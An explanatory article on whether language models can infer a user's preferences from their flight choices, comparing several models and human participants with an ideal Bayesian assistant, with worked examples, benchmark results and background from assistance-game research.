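# How well language models infer a user's preferences from the user's choices, compared with an ideal Bayesian assistant

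## Preferences as something an assistant must infer

A traveller books flights through a language model assistant. In each round, the assistant sees three new flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the traveller prefers. Nobody tells it whether the traveller minds a stopover or would pay extra to leave in the evening, so by the fifth round it can infer these preferences only from the four earlier choices. If it infers them correctly, its recommendations should improve over the rounds.

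Inferring what people want from what they do is an old problem in AI, called inverse reinforcement learning. The goal is to infer a person's reward function. For flights, this is a list of weights, one per feature, stating how much the traveller likes high or low values of that feature. A traveller who strongly prefers low fares and doesn't care when they leave would have a strongly negative weight on price and a weight of zero on departure time. If there are only a few features and possible weights, a computer can list every reward function the traveller might have, assign each a probability, and revise the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every choice. A program that does this is a Bayesian assistant. Researchers compare language models with it because Bayes' rule is the correct way to revise probabilities as long as the program's assumptions about travellers hold.

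### Why a choice is only partial evidence

If the traveller's first pick is both the cheapest and the shortest of the three flights, the assistant can't tell whether the traveller wanted to save money or time. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives a case where one feature may have outweighed another, in which a traveller picks an expensive JetBlue flight. The traveller may like expensive flights, or may like JetBlue enough to put up with the fare and would happily take a cheaper JetBlue flight tomorrow. Both explanations fit the choice, but they lead to different recommendations next time.

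A user's choice is more informative about their preferences with some option sets (the flights shown in one round) than with others. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a choice between two flights that differ in a single feature is direct evidence about that feature, and can be more informative than a choice between flights that differ in several. A good assistant should therefore revise its estimate of the user's preferences a lot after some choices and hardly at all after others.

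### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule turns this reasoning into arithmetic. The prior is the probability that the assistant gives to each reward function before it sees a choice. The likelihood is the probability that a traveller with that reward function would make the choice which the assistant then sees. The posterior is the probability of the reward function afterwards. Writing θ for a reward function, the rule is

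P(θ | choice) ∝ P(choice | θ) × P(θ)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". The program multiplies prior by likelihood for every θ and then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

A toy case with three possible travellers illustrates how an assistant can infer preferences. One always takes the cheapest flight, one the shortest and one the latest, and the assistant at first considers them equally probable. In round 1, the traveller picks flight A, which is both the cheapest and the shortest. In round 2, the cheapest flight is D, the shortest is E and the latest is F, and the traveller picks D.

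| Traveller who wants | Prior | Likelihood of picking A | Posterior after round 1 | Likelihood of picking D | Posterior after round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the cheapest flight | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| the shortest flight | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| the latest flight | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant uses its posterior from round 1 as its prior for round 2. Between the two rounds, the evidence supports price and duration equally, so the assistant can only guess between D and E. An assistant that always predicts the cheapest flight would correctly name D here, but with a traveller who wanted short flights, it would keep making the same mistake as long as the cheap flights were slow. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes language models without special training as often assuming, in the same way, that everyone wants the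 cheapest option.

The ones and zeros in the table are correct only if travellers always choose their favourite flight. If the assistant instead assumes that a traveller picks the favourite nine times in ten, and each of the other two flights one time in twenty, the same two choices leave about 94% of the probability on price, 5% on duration and the rest on late departure. The likelihood is therefore an assumption about how people choose, and an assistant that makes the wrong assumption can infer the wrong preferences even if its arithmetic is correct.

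### Adapting within a conversation, and adapting by training

A language model contains no explicit table of this sort. It is a network with billions of numerical weights, which are unrelated to the weights in a reward function. The network's weights are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. During a conversation, only the input text changes. By round 5, the input includes the record of the first four rounds, so the recommendation can depend on it. Researchers call adaptation without any change to the network's weights in-context learning. "In-context inference" is more exact when the model must infer a hidden fact, such as what the user likes.

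There is a theoretical case that in-context learning simply is Bayesian inference, or something close to it. A network that predicts text has trained on text from a great many kinds of source, and the best guess about the next word depends on which kind of source produced the words so far. *Everything Is Prediction* puts this as a formula, with z for the hidden source:

p(next word | text so far) = ∫ p(next word | z) p(z | text so far) dz

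The formula averages the sources' predictions, weighting each by the posterior probability of its source. If z is the traveller's reward function and the traveller's next choice replaces the next word, the formula describes an ideal predictor for the booking problem.

*Everything Is Prediction* reports that real networks only partly pass tests of how close they come to the ideal. For example, if a traveller's tastes are fixed, the order of their choices shouldn't affect the prediction, yet language models' predictions shift when someone reorders the examples in the prompt. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, cite several papers in favour of the Bayesian reading and one, by Falck and colleagues, against it. The theory doesn't settle what a given model will do with five rounds of flight choices,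 so it has to be tested.

Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the network's weights. Developers assemble example inputs with the outputs they want, and adjust the weights in small steps to make those outputs more probable. For the booking assistant, the examples are whole conversations. The main decision is whether the assistant's replies in them come from an oracle that always names the traveller's true choice or from the Bayesian assistant, including its wrong early guesses. Because the travellers differ from one conversation to the next, memorising any one traveller's tastes would help the network little, but it can learn to adapt better in context.

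### Assistants designed to be uncertain about people

Because a correct objective is hard to write down, some proposals in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want) have the machine treat the objective as unknown. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this as a game between a human who knows the reward function and a robot that doesn't, in which both receive the human's reward. They prove that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's posterior over reward functions, so the human's past behaviour matters to the robot only through that posterior. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) bases a safety argument on the same uncertainty. A robot that is unsure what a somewhat rational human wants has a positive incentive to let the human switch it off, because the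 human may know that the planned action is bad. Both proposals depend on the robot updating correctly on what people do, since it would lose its reason to defer if it became certain too early and would stay unhelpful if it never updated. The flight experiments test, in a small and clean case, whether a trained network can update correctly.

An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how much the inference depends on the likelihood. A human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48 and considers only her own two items, she will make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that assumes she chooses this way, and that initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally probable, will infer that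 she values a paperclip at between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. It will then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she will lose 0.04 in value on her own items, but the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better to consider what the robot will infer from her choice, and a robot that expects her to do so should interpret her choices differently. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states more generally that the likelihood in such games depends on the human's entire strategy and cannot be determined from the single action the robot sees.

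Each simulated user in the flight experiments is a program that picks the flight scoring highest under its own fixed reward function, without trying to teach the assistant its preferences. This is close to what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call demonstration by expert, where the human acts as though no robot were watching. That makes the flight task about the easiest form of the problem. A poor result on it would suggest that models would also struggle with the harder forms, but a good result wouldn't show whether they could handle them.

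Work on assistance games (the broader name for this kind of game) has moved toward language models. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, doesn't encourage a model to stay uncertain about a user's goals. It also notes that the alternative, an assistance game, needs a model of how humans respond, and that earlier models could differ a good deal from real behaviour. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) models the human with a language model instructed to play the user.

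Instead of having the network infer preferences, a designer could attach a Bayesian program to it and let the program track the probabilities, which is easy to do for flights. Qiu and colleagues argue that such hybrids work only where someone can specify the structure of the problem in advance, and that for something like ordinary web shopping, the range of possible preferences is too large and too hard to specify. If assistants are to infer preferences there, the network probably has to do a good part of the inference itself.

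### From FlightPref to the networks' internals

The flight setting comes from FlightPref, a task by Lin and colleagues in which users expressed their preferences in words. The researchers paired paid online workers and gave one worker in each pair a made-up reward function over eight flight features. That worker described the wanted flight in writing, and the other played the assistant. From the second round on, the assistant could either guess or ask for another description. Both players gained points for a right guess and lost points for a wrong one. The researchers collected 2,568 messages over 813 games. Some messages only identify a flight ("i like the flight that is $64"), some express a general preference ("anything but american"), and many do some of both.

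The program that Lin and colleagues built to interpret these messages was itself Bayesian. Its likelihood mixed two reasons a person might have for choosing certain words:

P(message | θ) = α × P_action(message | θ) + (1 − α) × P_reward(message | θ)

The first term covers messages meant to get the right flight booked now, the second covers messages meant to describe the speaker's tastes, and the researchers set α to one half. They then tested how often the program's estimate of the reward function picked the right flight from new random sets of three, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. The mixture was right 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the second term alone and 52.8% for the first alone. Its gain over the second term alone is small but statistically significant. Words helped most early in a game, because people mention the features they feel most strongly about,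 but they tend to mention the same ones again in later rounds. The flights they pointed to kept providing new information about all the features.

In FlightPref, neural networks interpreted the language and a separate, hand-built procedure did the updating. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference States?*, a workshop paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested whether a language model could do the updating itself. They gave a simple flight recommendation task to Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, and found that it performed poorly compared with an optimal Bayesian model. More importantly, its performance stayed level as it saw more of the user's choices. A low score is expected in the first round, when the model knows nothing about the user's tastes, but a score that never rises means that the choices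 are not usefully changing the recommendations.

The same six researchers, Qiu and colleagues, expanded this into a much larger study, which they first posted in March 2025 and last revised in January 2026. It appeared in *Nature Communications*. The study covers more model families, adds human participants as both assistants and users, and introduces fine-tuning on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations. Several other research groups had studied assistants that ask users about their preferences, but the assistant in this study must infer them from observation alone.

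That study did not settle how the fine-tuned models work internally, since a model can give the Bayesian assistant's answers without representing anything like its probabilities. In autumn 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for traces of the prior, likelihood and posterior in the same models' internal activity, then altered that activity to see whether the recommendations changed. Qiu and Linzen co-authored both studies, so the two aren't independent. Both also rely on fairly small models from 2024: Gemma 2 (9 billion weights), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion).

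## The flight task and how the Bayesian assistant works

Qiu and colleagues simplified FlightPref to find out whether a language model can infer preferences from choices alone. They kept Lin and colleagues' three flights per round, hidden reward function and five possible weights (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1). But they cut the number of features from eight to four and replaced the human user with a program that only reports which flight it chooses. Having fewer features reduces the number of possible lists of weights from 5⁸ = 390,625 to 5⁴ = 625, so a computer can easily check them all after each choice.

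### The conversation and the test

The simulated user first asks for help booking flights. It says that it has specific, fixed preferences and that the model must work them out without replying that it needs more information. It then lists three flights with their departure times, durations, numbers of stops and prices. In a sample conversation, flight 1 leaves at 2:00 p.m., takes two and a half hours with one stop and costs $370, while flight 2 leaves at 10:00 p.m., takes nearly four and a half hours without a stop and costs $730. The model recommends flight 1. The user replies that this is incorrect and that it prefers flight 2, then lists the next three flights. The conversation ends after five such rounds.

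The user reveals its preferred flight whatever the assistant recommends, so the assistant gains nothing by recommending a flight just to see how the user reacts. Every assistant sees the same evidence, unlike in FlightPref, where the assistant could ask for another description. Assistants can differ only in what they infer from the evidence and how they use those inferences to choose a recommendation.

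The recommendations made during the five rounds are a poor measure of what an assistant has learned, since each depends on which three flights were offered. Qiu and colleagues therefore test the assistant after every round on 100 new option sets, without telling it whether its answers are right. For each test, the model is given the record so far and a new option set, and its answer is not added to the record used in the next round. "Accuracy after round 1" is the share of new option sets on which an assistant picks the user's favourite after seeing one choice. The researchers repeat the procedure with three random seeds, each producing a different draw of flights, and average the results.

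### Flights and users as numbers

The Bayesian assistant works with numbers instead of text. Each feature runs from 0 for its lowest value to 1 for its highest. Departure time, duration and price can each take 11 evenly spaced values, and the number of stops can take three, which makes 3 × 11³ = 3,993 possible flights. Tsvilodub and colleagues, who reuse the task, give ten values per feature. However, nearly all the prices in the two papers' examples fit an 11-value scale from $100 to $1,000 in steps of $90.

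A reward function θ consists of four weights, one each for departure time, duration, stops and price. Writing φ₁(o) to φ₄(o) for the four feature values of a flight o, the user's reward from that flight is

r(o; θ) = θ₁φ₁(o) + θ₂φ₂(o) + θ₃φ₃(o) + θ₄φ₄(o)

The simulated user computes this for all three flights in the option set O and picks the one with the highest reward:

o* = argmax r(o; θ), over the flights o in O

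If two or more flights tie for the highest reward, the program picks one of them at random.

One of the users in the paper strongly prefers early departures, weakly prefers short flights and doesn't care about stops or price, so its weights are (−1, −0.5, 0, 0). It gets a choice between a half-hour flight at 5:12 p.m., a flight of about twelve hours at 3:36 p.m. and a flight of about ten hours at 10:00 p.m. Suppose that departure times run from 6:00 a.m. (0) to 10:00 p.m. (1) and durations from half an hour (0) to twenty hours (1). The rewards are then

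- 5:12 p.m.: −1 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0 = −0.70
- 3:36 p.m.: −1 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.90
- 10:00 p.m.: −1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −1.25

The user picks the 5:12 p.m. flight, which at $190 is also the cheapest of the three, although price played no part in the choice. In another option set, the same user's favourite is again the cheapest flight, at $100. In a third set, the user chooses a $370 flight that leaves at 6:00 a.m. over a $280 one. An assistant that saw these choices in order could not rule out that the user simply prefers low fares until it saw the third.

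Five possible weights on each of four features give 5⁴ = 625 reward functions. Qiu and colleagues exclude the one with four zeros, whose user would be indifferent between all flights, which leaves 624 simulated users. Some of these users have the same preferences. A user with weights (−1, −1, −1, −1) always picks the same flight as one with weights (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5), because halving every weight halves every reward and leaves their order unchanged. The researchers point out this equivalence but don't count the duplicates. Of the 624 reward functions, 80 use only the weights 0, 0.5 and −0.5, and doubling the weights in any of these gives another of the 624 with the same preferences, so the users have 544 distinct sets of preferences.

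All 624 users occur equally often, so 250 want cheap flights, 250 want expensive ones and 124 don't care about the price. The other three features divide the users in the same way. Real travellers aren't split this evenly, and Qiu and colleagues call their users highly simplified, noting that people don't always pick what suits them best and that their tastes can change. But the even split makes the test strict, because a model that treats everyone as preferring low fares will be wrong about most users' price preferences and can only correct this by learning from their choices.

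### From a choice to a recommendation

The Bayesian assistant starts with a uniform prior, which gives each of the 624 reward functions a probability of 1/624. After each round it applies Bayes' rule:

P(θ | O, o*) = P(o* | θ, O) × P(θ) / P(o* | O)

The likelihood P(o* | θ, O) is 1 if the chosen flight o* has the highest reward under θ, and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the total probability of all reward functions that fit the choice.

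With this kind of likelihood, the program rules out every reward function under which the user would have picked a different flight, then divides the probability equally among the rest. After five rounds, the posterior is uniform over the reward functions that fit all five choices. The order of the choices doesn't matter, because the program rules out the same reward functions in any order. It never restores a reward function it has ruled out, which becomes a problem when users sometimes choose against their own preferences.

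Ties make this procedure slightly inexact. If two flights tie for best under θ, the user picks each of them half the time, so the correct likelihood is one half, but the paper's formula allows only 0 or 1. Ties are most common for users who care only about the number of stops. Because stops can take only three values, at least two of three randomly drawn flights tie for best in four out of nine option sets. For users who care only about price, this happens about 13% of the time.

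To make a recommendation, the assistant averages the reward functions, weighting each by its posterior probability. The result is the posterior mean:

θ̄ = Σ P(θ | choices so far) × θ

It then recommends the flight with the highest r(o; θ̄), treating the average as though it were the user's actual reward function. Since reward is a weighted sum of the features, a flight's reward under the average weights equals its average reward under all the possible weights:

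r(o; θ̄) = Σ P(θ | choices so far) × r(o; θ)

The assistant therefore recommends the flight with the highest expected reward. Tsvilodub and colleagues describe this as maximising expected utility, the standard rule for decisions under uncertainty. They attribute the shortcut of using the posterior mean to an assumption that the features are independent, but the shortcut works without that assumption, for any posterior, as long as reward is a weighted sum of the features.

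### A worked example with eight users

A smaller version of the task has two features, duration and price, and weights of −1, 0 or 1. That gives 3² − 1 = 8 possible users, each with a prior probability of 1/8. Round 1 offers three flights, written as (duration, price): A (0.2, 0.7), B (0.8, 0.2) and C (0.5, 0.6). Round 2 offers D (0.3, 0.9), E (0.4, 0.1) and F (0.9, 0.5). The user picks A in round 1.

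| Weights (duration, price) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Would pick in round 1 | Posterior after the user picks A | Would pick in round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (−1, −1) | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.1 | A | 1/4 | E |
| (−1, 0) | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.5 | A | 1/4 | D |
| (−1, 1) | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.1 | A | 1/4 | D |
| (0, 1) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | A | 1/4 | D |
| (0, −1) | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.6 | B | 0 | E |
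| (1, −1) | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | B | 0 | F |
| (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | B | 0 | F |
| (1, 1) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | C | 0 | F |

Flight A is both the shortest and the most expensive of the three, so the user may like short flights, expensive flights or both. It may even dislike high fares, provided that it dislikes long flights as well. Four reward functions remain, with a mean weight of −0.75 on duration and 0.25 on price. Under this mean, the flights in round 2 have the following expected rewards:

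- D: −0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0
- E: −0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.1 = −0.275
- F: −0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = −0.55

The assistant recommends D, the favourite under three of the four remaining reward functions, so it has a 3/4 chance of being right. The user picks E. Only (−1, −1) fits both choices, so the user must want short, cheap flights, and from here on the assistant will always recommend the flight the user prefers, unless two flights tie. This choice gave the assistant more information than the previous one, because picking A cut the possible reward functions from eight to four, while picking E, which had a probability of only 1/4, cut them from four to one.

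If the user had picked B in round 1, three reward functions would have remained, and the assistant would have recommended F with a 2/3 chance of being right. If the user had picked C, only (1, 1) would have remained, and the assistant would have been certain. Across all eight users, it gets round 2 right for six, or 75%. It reasons correctly about the other two as well, but their first choices fit several reward functions, and the average of those functions favoured a flight that these users did not prefer.

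The example also shows why the assistant keeps a probability for every complete list of weights instead of separate probabilities for each feature's weight. After round 1, duration has a weight of 0 with probability 1/4, and price has a weight of −1 with probability 1/4. A program that stored only these separate probabilities and multiplied them would give (0, −1) a probability of 1/16, even though a user with those weights would have picked B. Its recommendation in round 2 would be the same, because the mean weights are the same, but its next update would still include a combination that round 1 had ruled out.

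### Why the ideal scores 58% and then 81%

On the full task, the Bayesian assistant's accuracy is 58% after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for random guessing. An assistant that knew the user's reward function would get everything right except some ties. The Bayesian assistant has to infer that function, and five choices seldom provide enough evidence to determine it fully.

A choice between three flights divides the 624 users into at most three groups. The assistant learns which group its user belongs to, and that group contains at least 208 users on average, or more if the groups are uneven. Five rounds allow at most 3⁵ = 243 different sequences of choices, so no fixed series of five option sets could distinguish all 544 distinct sets of preferences.

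Random option sets do worse than designed ones because a later choice often repeats what an earlier one has shown. If the assistant has worked out that its user wants early departures, and one of the next three flights leaves much earlier than the others, the assistant will probably learn little from the user's choice. On the test set used by Tsvilodub and colleagues, the assistant is 81.1% accurate in round five. They also attribute the remaining errors to the evidence, which may leave several preferences possible.

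The assistant can still be right 81% of the time without identifying the user, because users with similar weights usually agree. A user with weights (−1, −0.5, 0, 0) and one with (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5) will pick the same flight from most option sets, so the assistant needs to tell them apart only when price decides the choice. The 81% is also an average over users. Qiu and colleagues report that accuracy varies widely from one user to another, though less in later rounds.

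They also tested what happens when the evidence is better. They measured how informative a choice is by how much it raises the log probability of the user's true reward function, θ*:

gain = log P(θ* | choice) − log P(θ*)

When the assistant updates by eliminating reward functions, the information gain from a choice is the logarithm of the ratio of the number of reward functions before the choice to the number left after it. In the worked example, the gain is log 2 in round 1 and log 4 in round 2. The researchers drew 5,000 option sets at random, calculated the gain from each and selected sets with the gain they wanted. After five rounds of highly informative sets, the assistant's accuracy was almost perfect.

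The assistant stays at 81% mainly because five random option sets reveal little about the user's preferences, not because of how it updates. A booking service couldn't reproduce the near-perfect result by showing more informative flights, because how much the assistant learns depends on which flight the user will pick. The researchers could calculate this in advance only because they knew the user's reward function.

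### Whether any system could score higher

Qiu and colleagues present the Bayesian assistant's accuracy as the best any system can achieve on this task and use it as an upper bound for language models. van Steenkiste and Linzen call its strategy optimal. This is true of the assistant's beliefs. Its prior matches the way the researchers generate users, its likelihood matches the way those users choose (apart from ties), and no other program could infer more accurate probabilities from the same choices.

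The recommendation is another matter. The assistant picks the flight with the highest expected reward, but the test counts how often the recommended flight is the user's favourite. To get the most matches, an assistant should add up the posterior probability of all the reward functions under which each flight comes out on top, and recommend the flight with the largest total:

argmax Σ P(θ | choices so far) × 1[o is the favourite under θ]

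where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The two rules often agree. If a flight is the favourite under every remaining reward function, for instance, then it also has the highest expected reward. But they can disagree, as the following counterexample shows. It is an independent derivation, and neither Qiu and colleagues nor Tsvilodub and colleagues give it.

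Suppose that an assistant has narrowed its user down to two possibilities. With probability 0.6, the user has a weight of −0.5 on price and cares about nothing else. With probability 0.4, the user has a weight of −1 on duration and cares about nothing else. The mean weights are −0.3 on price and −0.4 on duration. The assistant must choose between two flights:

| Flight | Price | Duration | Expected reward | Probability of being the favourite |
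| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.3 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.38 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.2 = −0.20 | 0.4 |

B scores higher under the posterior mean, but the user is more likely to want A. An assistant that always recommended A here would match the user's choice 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the Bayesian assistant, even though both have the same beliefs about the user.

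The same thing can happen in the flight task, although this particular posterior can't arise there because all the remaining reward functions are equally probable, so two remaining functions would each have a probability of one half. In the eight-user example, if the user has picked A and round 2 instead offers G (0.4, 0.8), H (0.3, 0.3) and J (0.7, 0.9), the expected rewards are −0.10 for G, −0.15 for H and −0.30 for J, so the assistant recommends G. However, G has the highest reward only under (−1, 1), while H has the highest reward under both (−1, −1) and (−1, 0). The recommendation therefore has a 1/4 chance of being right, and H would have had a 1/2 chance.

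The difference is even clearer before the first choice. Every reward function in the prior has a counterpart with all the signs reversed, so the mean weights are zero, every flight has an expected reward of zero and the assistant can only guess. But the three flights are not equally likely to be the user's favourite. In round 1 of the eight-user example, four users prefer A, three prefer B and only one prefers C, because C lies between the other two on both features. Guessing A would be right for half the users. The prior in the full task has the same symmetry, so a rule that learns nothing about the user can also be right more than a third of the time there by avoiding flights that lie between the others.

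Neither paper reports a score for the rule that maximises matches, so it is unknown how much accuracy the Bayesian assistant loses in this way after five rounds. It can lose accuracy only on option sets where the remaining reward functions rank different flights first, and such sets should become rarer as it eliminates more reward functions. Anyone with the researchers' code could calculate the exact loss by changing the assistant's last step. Until someone does, 81% is a strong benchmark, but it has not been shown to be the highest possible accuracy.

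The assistant's rule is arguably a reasonable way to treat travellers. In the two-flight example, recommending B to the user who cares about price lowers that user's reward by 0.1, while recommending A to the user who cares about duration lowers that user's reward by 0.6. Many people would accept more frequent small errors in exchange for fewer large ones. But this argument depends on the size of the weights, which a user's choices don't fully reveal. A user whose only preference is a weight of −1 on price always picks the same flight as one whose only preference is a weight of −0.5 on price, so no amount of evidence can separate them, yet the first has twice the influence on the mean.

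The choice of rule affects how to interpret a language model's Bayes accuracy, the share of cases in which it picks the same flight as the Bayesian assistant. A model that had the right beliefs and always picked the user's most probable favourite would disagree with the assistant wherever the two rules differ, which would lower its Bayes accuracy but raise its direct accuracy. This matters little for a model far below 81%, and more for one close to it.

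Language models also start at a disadvantage unrelated to either rule. The Bayesian assistant gets the features as numbers, and its program already specifies that reward is a weighted sum, that each weight has one of five values, that all 624 users are equally common, and that users never choose against their preferences. A language model gets the flights described in words, with an opening message that the user's preferences are specific and won't change.

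## How models score without special training

Qiu and colleagues tested eight language models on the flight task, and most did little better than random guessing when given only the text of a conversation. The eight were two sizes each of Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, plus OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their developers had trained them to follow instructions, but not to do this task. The researchers always took each model's most probable answer, so its replies were not random.

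The table gives each assistant's direct accuracy, which is the share of option sets on which it names the user's favourite flight. The sizes in the models' names are in billions of weights.

| Assistant | After round 1 (%) | After round 5 (%) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 | 40 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 38 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45 | 58 | 13 |
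| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 49 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 | 6 |
| People | 39 | 47 | 8 |
| Bayesian assistant | 58 | 81 | 23 |
| Random guessing | 33 | 33 | 0 |

The smallest model in each family barely improves after seeing more of the user's choices. With four more choices, Llama 8B gains two percentage points in accuracy, while Gemma 9B and Qwen 7B gain none. Qiu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the scores of these three language models and estimated their accuracy at 37.0%. The 95% confidence interval, 30.6% to 43.5%, includes the 33% expected from guessing.

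van Steenkiste and Linzen summarise the results by saying that performance often levelled off after a single interaction. Llama 70B is the clearest exception. It gains 13 points, more than half of the Bayesian assistant's 23, and after five choices it is as accurate as the Bayesian assistant is after one. Qwen 32B and Gemini 1.5 Pro gain 7 and 6 points. "No updating" is a fair description of the small models, and nearly so of GPT-4.1 Mini, but it doesn't fit all eight.

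In all three families, the larger model gains more than the smaller one. Size probably helps, although the two Llama models come from different releases (3.1 and 3.3), so newer training may explain part of the gap between them. GPT-4.1 Mini dates from early 2025 and the rest from 2024, so all of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. None is one of the later models trained to write out long reasoning before answering.

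### What a fixed guess could score

A score above 33% doesn't prove that a model has learned anything from the user, but the symmetry of the simulated users limits what it can score without learning. Suppose that an assistant always recommends the cheapest flight. Whenever this is right for one user, it is wrong for the mirror image with all the weights reversed, so across the pair the assistant can be right at most half the time. If the cheapest flight is the second choice of both, it is wrong twice. Leaving ties aside, this gives

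accuracy = (1 − probability that the recommended flight is the user's second choice) / 2

A flight picked at random is the second choice 33% of the time, and the cheapest flight is the second choice a little less often. No rule that ignores the user's choices can score above 50%. This argument follows from how Qiu and colleagues generate their users, though they don't make it.

Gemma's 37% is therefore about what a fixed rule that ignores the user's choices might score. Llama 70B's 58% can't come from any such rule, and Gemini's 51% is just over the limit. Gains between rounds 1 and 5 are also evidence that a model uses the user's choices, because a fixed rule would score the same after both rounds.

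Tsvilodub and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B's mistakes were unlike the sensible ones the Bayesian assistant makes when it has little evidence. When they retested the model, its Bayes accuracy, or agreement with the Bayesian assistant, was close to chance on the original test. It was also close to chance when they shuffled the earlier rounds and when they replaced one or three of the user's choices with random ones.

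### People as assistants

To see how well people do the same task, Qiu and colleagues recruited 720 participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and paid them $12 an hour. They selected 48 of the 624 simulated users, keeping strong and mild preferences in their usual proportions, and assigned 15 different participants to each.

Each participant began by guessing the user's preferences, rating every feature from 1 (a strong preference for low values) to 5 (a strong preference for high values). In each of five rounds, they read the same kind of flight descriptions as the models, recommended a flight, learned which one was correct and rated the user's preferences again. They could look back at earlier rounds. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an easy attention check at the end, which used flights that differed in only one feature. The median participant took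 just under eight minutes.

People's accuracy rose from 39% to 47% (p = 0.002). This is a larger gain than any model's except Llama 70B's, but it leaves people 34 points below the Bayesian assistant. Even adults who are paying attention get more than half of their final recommendations wrong, which shows how hard the task is and helps in interpreting the models' low scores.

The comparison with the models isn't exact. The models were tested on 100 new option sets after each round, whereas participants were scored on the flights they saw during the rounds, so the participants' last recommendation drew on four choices instead of five. Participants' scores also didn't necessarily rise from one round to the next, and they are noisier because each person made only one recommendation per round. People may have had an advantage, though, because they had to rate the user's preferences after every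 round, a step missing from the models' main test that probably made people think about what the user wanted.

Whether people or models score higher also depends on the sample. In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the researchers assigned three participants to each of 123 simulated users. People's accuracy rose from 43% to 57%, above Gemini 1.5 Pro's 51%. In the larger experiment that replaced it, people finished four points below Gemini. People learned from the choices in both experiments, but it is unclear whether they learn better than the best of the eight models.

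Qiu and colleagues suggest that people with little evidence fall back on simple rules, such as always picking the cheapest flight. Their example is the user described earlier, who prefers early departures and, less strongly, short flights. Ten of the 15 participants recommended the cheapest flight in one option set, where it was correct, and nine did in another, where it was wrong. But only five recommended it in a third set, where it was again correct. In all three sets, the most popular recommendation was the shortest flight or tied for shortest, so these participants may have been favouring short flights instead. Three option sets are too few to tell which rule they followed, if any.

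### Attempts to rescue Gemma 2 9B

Gemma may have scored only 37% because of how Qiu and colleagues ran the test. They therefore repeated it several times, each time changing a different condition that could explain the low score.

Gemma's low accuracy was not caused by its earlier mistakes. The usual conversation includes Gemma's recommendations from earlier rounds, most of them wrong, and a network trained to continue text might keep making wrong recommendations. The researchers tested this by rewriting the record so that the assistant had recommended the right flight every time, and Gemma's accuracy was 36%. The rewritten record also makes the test more like few-shot prompting, the common practice of showing a model solved examples before giving it a new problem.

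Gemma might also do better if it writes out its reasoning before it answers, which is what chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to do. The researchers prompted Gemma to estimate, for each feature, the probability of each point on the five-point scale, and then to use those probabilities to choose a flight. This is roughly the Bayesian assistant's method. Gemma scored 39%, the best result of any of these changes. In a two-step version, the researchers first added Gemma's own estimates of the user's preferences to the conversation and then asked for a recommendation, and Gemma scored 38%.

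Instructions to reason step by step weren't enough for Gemma 2 in these results, but reasoning in words might still help. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might work better, and Gemma 2 predates models trained specifically for long chains of reasoning.

The difficulty of converting descriptions into quantities doesn't explain Gemma's low score. Unlike the Bayesian assistant, Gemma has to work out from the text that a 16-hour flight is long and a 30-minute one is short. But when the researchers gave it the features as numbers instead, its accuracy was still only 36%. If anything, the ordinary descriptions worked slightly better, perhaps because they look more like the text in the model's training data.

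Extending the conversation from five rounds to 30 left Gemma's accuracy at 37%, which suggests that Gemma isn't simply learning more slowly than the Bayesian assistant. Its accuracy also didn't depend on how informative the option sets were, even though highly informative sets make the Bayesian assistant almost perfect. This is arguably the most damaging result of the series, because five choices from highly informative sets are easier to learn from than 30 from random sets.

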